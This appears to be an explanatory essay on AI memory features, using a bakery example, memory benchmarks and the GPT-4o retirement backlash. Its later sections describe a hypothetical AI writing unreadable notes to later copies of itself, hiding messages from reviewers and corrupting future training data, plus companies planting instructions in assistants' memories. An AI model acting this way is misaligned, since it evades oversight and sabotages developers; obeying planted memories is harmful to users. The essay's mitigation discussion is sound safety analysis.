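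The users had many reasons of their own for wanting GPT-4o back. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, they describe losing, without warning, the time they had spent learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. Some wrote as if OpenAI had taken away a trusted colleague. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. About 8,500 were about people's experiences with the model, and about 6,300 were about collective action. OpenAI (2026) said it brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to a newer one.

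In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. In response, the movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust". By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some remaining users were already building their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

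The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. This is a simple form of selection, since a model that people will fight for stays available longer than one they won't miss, without the model needing any foresight. The selection was weak, because a tiny, devoted group could delay OpenAI's decision but not reverse it. Its members could save only what they had written down.

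## How memory features take over the carrier's work

Users who saved a chatbot character as text and loaded it into a new chat were doing by hand what AI products now do automatically. On the third view of the bakery, the baker's work as carrier was bound to end this way. She kept the state because the chatbot had nowhere to store it, and she chose when to resume because the chatbot couldn't start by itself. Both were gaps in a product, and companies have a commercial reason to close them because users dislike explaining the same lease repeatedly. If that view is right, the human carrier was a temporary stage, like the operators who once connected telephone calls by hand.

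The case is strongest for returning to a project, where people are least reliable. If the product starts the sessions, the project continues until the user stops it. With a 5% chance that the user cancels after each session, the project would reach its tenth session 63% of the time, compared with 13% if the user had to come back for each session and did so four times out of five. A project that would once have ended when the user lost interest might now keep running.

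### How a product carries state

A memory feature leaves the model as stateless as before. Ordinary software keeps a store of text and adds some of it to the user's message. If $D_k$ is the store at session $k$, $u_k$ is what the user types and $a_k$ is the reply, then

$$a_k = M\big(R(D_k, u_k),\ u_k\big), \qquad D_{k+1} = W(D_k, u_k, a_k)$$

Here $R$ selects what to read from the store and $W$ selects what to write to it. The baker used to do both when she put together the text for the next session.

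The simplest store is a list of facts. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a user who has mentioned that she owns a neighbourhood coffee shop. When she later wants a post to celebrate a new location, ChatGPT already has that fact in its context. Users can ask ChatGPT to remember something, or it can pick up details by itself.

A list of facts contains only what seemed worth saving at the time. Searching old transcripts delays that choice until the user asks a question. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) uses a typical design for a series of experiments. A program cuts the transcripts into overlapping 512-character pieces, and a small model converts each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the user asks a question, the program finds the 30 pieces closest to it in meaning or wording. Another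 model ranks them again, and the best 15 go into the prompt.

An agent can also keep its own notes. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) complain that people have had to manage the model's context for it, and they trained models called StateLM to manage their own. StateLM reads part of a long document, writes the key facts in a notebook, deletes the original text from its context and moves on. The researchers took 3,300 recorded runs by Claude Opus 4.1, discarded those that ended in a wrong answer or didn't clear the context in time, trained on the rest, and then used reinforcement learning. StateLM scored up to 52% on a test of web research, while standard models scored about 5%. Much of that gap probably comes from standard models running out of context space. The notebook lasted for only one task, but a product that saves the file can supply it again in later sessions.

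Products also summarise long conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that since November 2025, most chats with Claude can continue indefinitely because earlier messages are summarised when the chat approaches its limit. Repeated summarising can lose details. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have about a 49% chance of surviving 14 summaries.

This text has no effect until something calls the model. A *scheduled start* is a clock program that sends the model a stored instruction at a set time. In a monitoring task, the model checks the web or the user's connected accounts and contacts her only if it finds something worth reporting. An event such as a new message can also start a run. In all these cases, the user either wrote $u_k$ weeks earlier or didn't write it at all.

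### When these features arrived

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and Anthropic's *Release notes* give dates for most of these features. An August 2025 entry in Anthropic's notes covers search over past chats, and Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reports that the first memory feature for Claude went to business customers in September 2025.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Claude |
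| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory across chats | February 2024, as a test | September 2025, for business customers |
| Use of past chats | April 2025 | August 2025, when the user asks for a search |
| Memory for free users | September 2024 | March 2026 |
| Scheduled tasks | January 2025 | November 2025 in a browser, February 2026 in Cowork |
| Saved memories that update as things change | June 2026 | July 2026 |
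| Proactive agent | September 2026 | October 2026 |

Google's Gemini also keeps information between conversations. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) lists it with ChatGPT, Claude and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw as examples of a change most AI products have now made. Some designs summarise conversations, some extract people and facts, and others look up old exchanges when a new question resembles them.

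The scheduling features matter more for the baker's role than their modest descriptions suggest. Since July 2026, Cowork has been able to run scheduled tasks while all of the user's devices are offline. OpenAI's *dots*, introduced in September, are agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do without asking. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, and since late October some users' dots have texted them first. OpenAI first offered dots to some of its Pro and business subscribers, and Anthropic followed in October with a preview of Claude Duet, a proactive agent for its Pro and Max subscribers.

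Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now has a test feature that suggests the user's next message. The baker can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab, but she still has to send it. So a product can draft even the request for the next step, which was the one thing she always had to supply.

### The bakery with memory switched on

Suppose the baker starts again in late 2026 with memory on, her email connected and an agent that can work between conversations. She still has to tell the AI that she wants a bakery. After that, the AI keeps the plan in its memory, so she doesn't have to keep it on her wall.

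In week 6 the agent recommends the larger shop, but she rents the smaller one. The first time, session 4 began with no record of that disagreement. Now the store can hold both the recommendation and her decision, so later advice could consider why she turned down the larger shop. In week 14 the inspector's refusal arrives by email and triggers an agent run. The agent already has the floor plan and the oven's width, so it drafts a reply and asks three plumbers for quotes. If the plumber she chooses doesn't turn up, a monitoring task could detect the missing invoice and text her. In week 23 the rota avoids a flour delivery at five in the morning if the lease is in the store and the search finds the right clause.

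The baker's reports also matter less. OpenAI lets American users connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, so an agent could work from the month's takings instead of her memory of a good week. On Macs, an optional feature records what users do in selected apps so that they don't have to explain it. She would still have to report that the loaves are dense, because neither feature can detect that.

| Her job | What a product can now do | What is left for her |
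| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying out the steps | Write to suppliers, fill in forms, place orders | Baking, fitting the oven, signing the lease |
| Carrying the state | Keep the plan, the letters and earlier advice | Supplying whatever never reaches a connected account |
| Choosing when to resume | Start at a set time or when an email arrives | Deciding to stop |
| Filtering the advice | Compare a new step with limits she has set | Deciding what she wants and how much to risk |

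Of the work the baker still does, she is most likely to lose the physical part, because an agent with money can hire people such as plumbers to do most of it. Legal authority is harder to transfer, because somebody has to be the tenant, the borrower and the employer. When the agent Luna ran a shop in San Francisco, Andon Labs took the lease and employed the staff. But the baker can give away much of that authority in advance. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether it asks every time before using a connected app, only before making changes, or only before important changes. Under the last setting, the baker no longer decides which changes are important enough to review.

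Her judgement remains, so the third view goes too far if it means that the person was only ever a carrier. A store can record that she wants a small shop on her own street, but the preference is still hers, and the record won't change if she changes her mind without telling anyone. OpenAI's limits on ChatGPT's scheduled tasks also presuppose that someone is paying attention. Tasks can't run more than once an hour, and unattended ones may pause after a period of inactivity, though OpenAI could loosen either limit at any time.

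### Exact words and outdated facts

To replace the baker as carrier, a store would have to supply the right information at the right moment. An's experiments tested what the store should contain. He changed only the stored text and kept the search method, the answering model and the judge fixed. The text was either the original conversation or facts and decisions a model had extracted from it.

| Test | Original wording | Extracted notes |
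| --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo, 699 questions about conversations held over many sessions | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| LongMemEval-S, 500 questions, each with a much longer history | 67.4% | 45.4% |

The notes did worse because they left out details. In one of An's examples, a user asks a chatbot to use type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) everywhere, and a summary drops "everywhere" and records only a preference for type hints. In a separate test of such details, rolling summaries produced the exact wording 14% of the time, compared with 91% for a search of the original text. A lease has many such details, and a summary could easily turn "No deliveries before seven without written consent" into "prefers later deliveries".

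Extraction did better on some tests. When An planted facts that fit the extractor's categories and asked questions that combined several of them, the system using notes passed 81% of the time, while the matching systems using original text passed only about 25%. The systems using original text were also worse at declining to answer when the conversation didn't contain the answer. The answering model was GPT-4o, which is old by now, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current products, though even a better model can't recover wording that wasn't stored.

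Memories stored in their original wording can also go out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect when a user's statement makes an earlier memory out of date without contradicting it outright. In one kind of case, both statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up the electricity and water for a new flat in Portland. In the harder kind, a change in one thing undermines a memory about another. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, a plan for next week's commute shouldn't involve a bicycle.

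In week 11 the baker says she'll save money by buying flour by the pallet and keeping it in the back corner of the bakery. In week 14 the plumber puts a sink in that corner. The baker never says that the bulk flour plan is canceled, because it's obvious to anyone standing in the shop.

The researchers wrote 400 of these cases and placed each within up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. They then asked three questions about each. The first was whether the old fact still held. The second assumed that it did, as in a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request that mentioned neither fact, such as one for a commuting plan.

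| System | Same thing, asked directly | Same thing, old fact assumed | Same thing, ordinary request | All six kinds of question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 15.7% |
| LightMem, a memory system using GPT-4o mini | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, the researchers' own system using GPT-4o mini | 91% | 78% | 32% | 68.0% |

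Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always identified the old fact as out of date, usually answered as if it were still true when a question assumed it. LightMem's search found the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but LightMem still gave a wrong answer in 99% of those cases. When new information came in, LightMem often found the old entry it should have replaced, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

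CUPMem checks old entries when it writes to the store instead of when it answers. For each new piece of information, a model looks for old entries that might be affected, including entries about other subjects, and decides whether to keep, replace or retire them. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68%. Most of the gain came from the two kinds of question that mention the old fact. On the requests closest to normal use, CUPMem scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

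A model wrote these cases to be tricky, and some of the expected answers are debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the expected answer is that the user has moved, though a sensible assistant might ask. The newest models would probably do much better, and OpenAI said its June 2026 update was meant to reduce stale and contradictory memories. I still expect this difficulty to shrink more slowly than the others, because many of the relevant changes never come up in a chat.

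A human carrier does this kind of updating with almost no effort because she lives in the world that changed. The baker may forget to mention the lease, but she won't ask for help storing flour where the sink is. Products also leave some things out deliberately. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that, by default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health. This protection is reasonable, but if the baker mentions a back injury in one session, Claude may suggest cheaper flour in heavier sacks in the next.

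### What changes when the store is the carrier

The baker had ten opportunities to notice that the project was heading in a direction she didn't want. A task that runs every hour for the same 25 weeks would run 4,200 times. Suppose a tenth of those runs each nudged the business one step towards being larger or smaller, with a 60% chance of favouring larger. The bias would add up to 84 steps on average, compared with a typical random variation of about 20. Even if all ten of the baker's sessions had nudged the business with the same bias, it would have added up to only two steps, compared with a random variation of about three.

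Carrying the plan between sessions also meant reading it. She had to type it in to start session 4, and she would have seen a line about moving to bigger premises each time. A memory store adds the same line to the context without showing it to her. She can check the settings, but she has no particular reason to do so on a busy morning.

| | Person | Product's store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error | Leaves something out | Keeps something that is no longer true |
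| Speed | Days or weeks between sessions | Up to a run every hour in ChatGPT's scheduled tasks |
| Chance to object | Each time she types or acts | When she reads the store or gets a request for approval |
| Where a belief came from | She may remember who told her | Often lost when a model shortens the text |
| Moving to another product | She retypes or pastes what she needs | She may be able to transfer everything at once |

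Yang and Iqbal note that recent products increasingly let users import and export their memories, so the baker could switch to another company's product without losing six months of history. But any bias in the text would go with her, and she'd be less likely to drop a bad line than if she had to type it all out.

A person is a safer carrier than a memory store only when they understand the text and might refuse to pass it on. Lopez's users pasted coded messages between chatbots without reading them, and they were willing to help a character spread, whereas a file is neutral. A memory store has no point at which someone could refuse unless the product's designers add one.

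### How a rare disposition could spread

In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argues that memory could turn a mostly harmless AI system into a dangerous one. He imagines an AI that sometimes comes to dislike how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something trivial about this, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a note to later copies of itself that people can't read. Those copies read the note, some come to share the concern, and they write notes of their own. Eventually the concern might be strong enough for them to corrupt the training data of future models.

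Most of a model's brief preferences, such as one for short sentences, would have no lasting effect, because the model has no reason to pass them on to its successors. Mallen argues that a value concerned with long-term influence has an advantage, because a model that holds it does have a reason to.

Tests before release could easily miss this. If a model writes such a note in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing one, while ten million conversations with real users would produce about 100. The dangerous version may also exist only after months in which some notes survive and others disappear. Testers could fill an artificial store with as much text as a real one, but Mallen doubts that they could reproduce that process.

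Whether the notes spread depends on how many more each one leads to. If a note produces $r$ new notes per round on average and then drops out of use, one note becomes

$$r^n$$

notes after $n$ rounds. With $r = 1.2$, that is about 38 after 20 rounds. With $r = 0.8$, the notes almost certainly die out.

For the products most people use, $r$ should be low, because each user has a separate store. A strange note in the baker's memory can affect her next session, but it could reach the memory of the bakery across town only through a person, as the seeds and spores did. Mallen's scenario better fits a company where thousands of copies of a model may work in the same code and read the same documents and messages. Coding agents that share a file of project instructions already have a small common memory.

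Mallen called the risk speculative. In 2025 he knew of no clear example and wasn't sure whether the values would spread through a memory bank, shared documents or further training. There still seems to be no public case of a model spreading its own aim through a product's memory. This is only weakly reassuring, because few products had memories that many agents both wrote and read before 2026.

### If the model itself goes on learning

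All the products above keep their memories as text outside the model. Under *continual learning*, a system would keep improving from its work after release, in some versions by changing the model itself. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs in which a model updates some of its internal numbers during use. Such a model wouldn't be stateless. The survey lists drift and instability among the main risks.

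The safety problem comes partly from the order of training. At present, a developer's safety training is close to the last thing that changes a model, so testers examine roughly what the public will get. A model that learns on the job keeps changing after release, and nobody chose what it learns there with safety in mind. If its work rewards sales, for example, it may become pushier, much as people do. The results of tests done before release then no longer fully apply to it.

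Memory also lets a model's reflections carry over between sessions. If a stateless model reasons its way to an odd conclusion about its goals, the conclusion is lost when the session ends. A model that can save the conclusion may build on it next time, perhaps by combining several modest values into a simpler, more sweeping one. That could be an improvement, as it sometimes is in people, but developers have little idea how to predict whether it will be.

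How bad this is depends mostly on whether the changes are readable and limited. If everything an agent has learned is in a text file, people can inspect the file and delete it to return to the model they tested. Changes to the weights are far harder to interpret and can take the model further from its starting point. The disadvantage of text is that an agent can copy a file much more easily than it can copy a large model. An agent whose whole character is in its files could start another like itself on any computer with access to a similar model.

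Continual learning could also help with safety. Developers could correct a misbehaving agent quickly instead of waiting for the next model, and an honest agent that remembered what it did last week could give a better account of it. On balance, I think text is the better form of memory for now, and companies may well agree, because a memory that customers can read is also easier to sell.

### Memories that companies plant

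A memory store can carry an aim its user didn't choose, and the clearest evidence of this comes from advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant instructions in people's AI assistants so that the assistants would remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different examples from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

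Microsoft counted attempts, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft also sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, somebody found the idea promising enough to distribute ready-made tools for it.

The baker's assistant might favour one oven maker in session 5 because of a page she looked at in week 2. An ordinary advertisement could also influence her, but she might remember that it was an advertisement. In the memory store, the instruction may look like one of her own preferences. Microsoft warns that users may not realise anything has happened or know how to check.

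This differs from Mallen's scenario because the aim came from a company, and no model needed a goal of its own. It does support his argument about the channel. A sentence saved to memory once can influence many later sessions without anyone carrying it or agreeing with it.

### Resets, separate stores and readable text

Mallen suggests several ways to keep notes from spreading, and some already exist in consumer products, mainly for privacy and convenience. The simplest is to delete the memory from time to time. If $r = 1.2$, a reset every 10 rounds stops one note from growing beyond about six copies. But a reset has to clear every place where the text is stored. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that came from it, or vice versa, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats if the user turns memory back on.

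Separate memory stores limit where a saved note can be used. ChatGPT has offered projects with their own memory since August 2025. Conversations in such a project can't draw on memories from outside it, and other chats can't draw on anything from the project. If the baker keeps the bakery in one project and her family's finances in another, a planted preference for a lender in one is less likely to affect the answers she gets in the other. But useful facts don't cross over either, so she has to carry them between projects herself.

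Readable text gives people a chance to catch what the other measures miss. Claude now keeps its memories as short files sorted by topic, which users can edit or delete, and ChatGPT shows a summary that users can correct. Reviewers wouldn't have to find every bad note, because removing a quarter of them in each round would lower $r$ from 1.2 to 0.9, and the notes would gradually disappear. This assumes that reviewers can recognize a bad note, but Mallen points out that a model might hide a message in innocent-looking text. Mallen also notes that developers may give up readable memory if another kind works better.

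He also suggests using a copy of the model without the memory to monitor the one that has it. The monitor can't have picked up anything from the store, but it also lacks the history it would need to recognise some bad actions. The baker can do something similar with a temporary chat, which neither uses nor creates memories. If she pastes in the plan and asks what is wrong with it, she gets an opinion that isn't shaped by six months of notes. She is the carrier again for that question, because she has to decide what to include.
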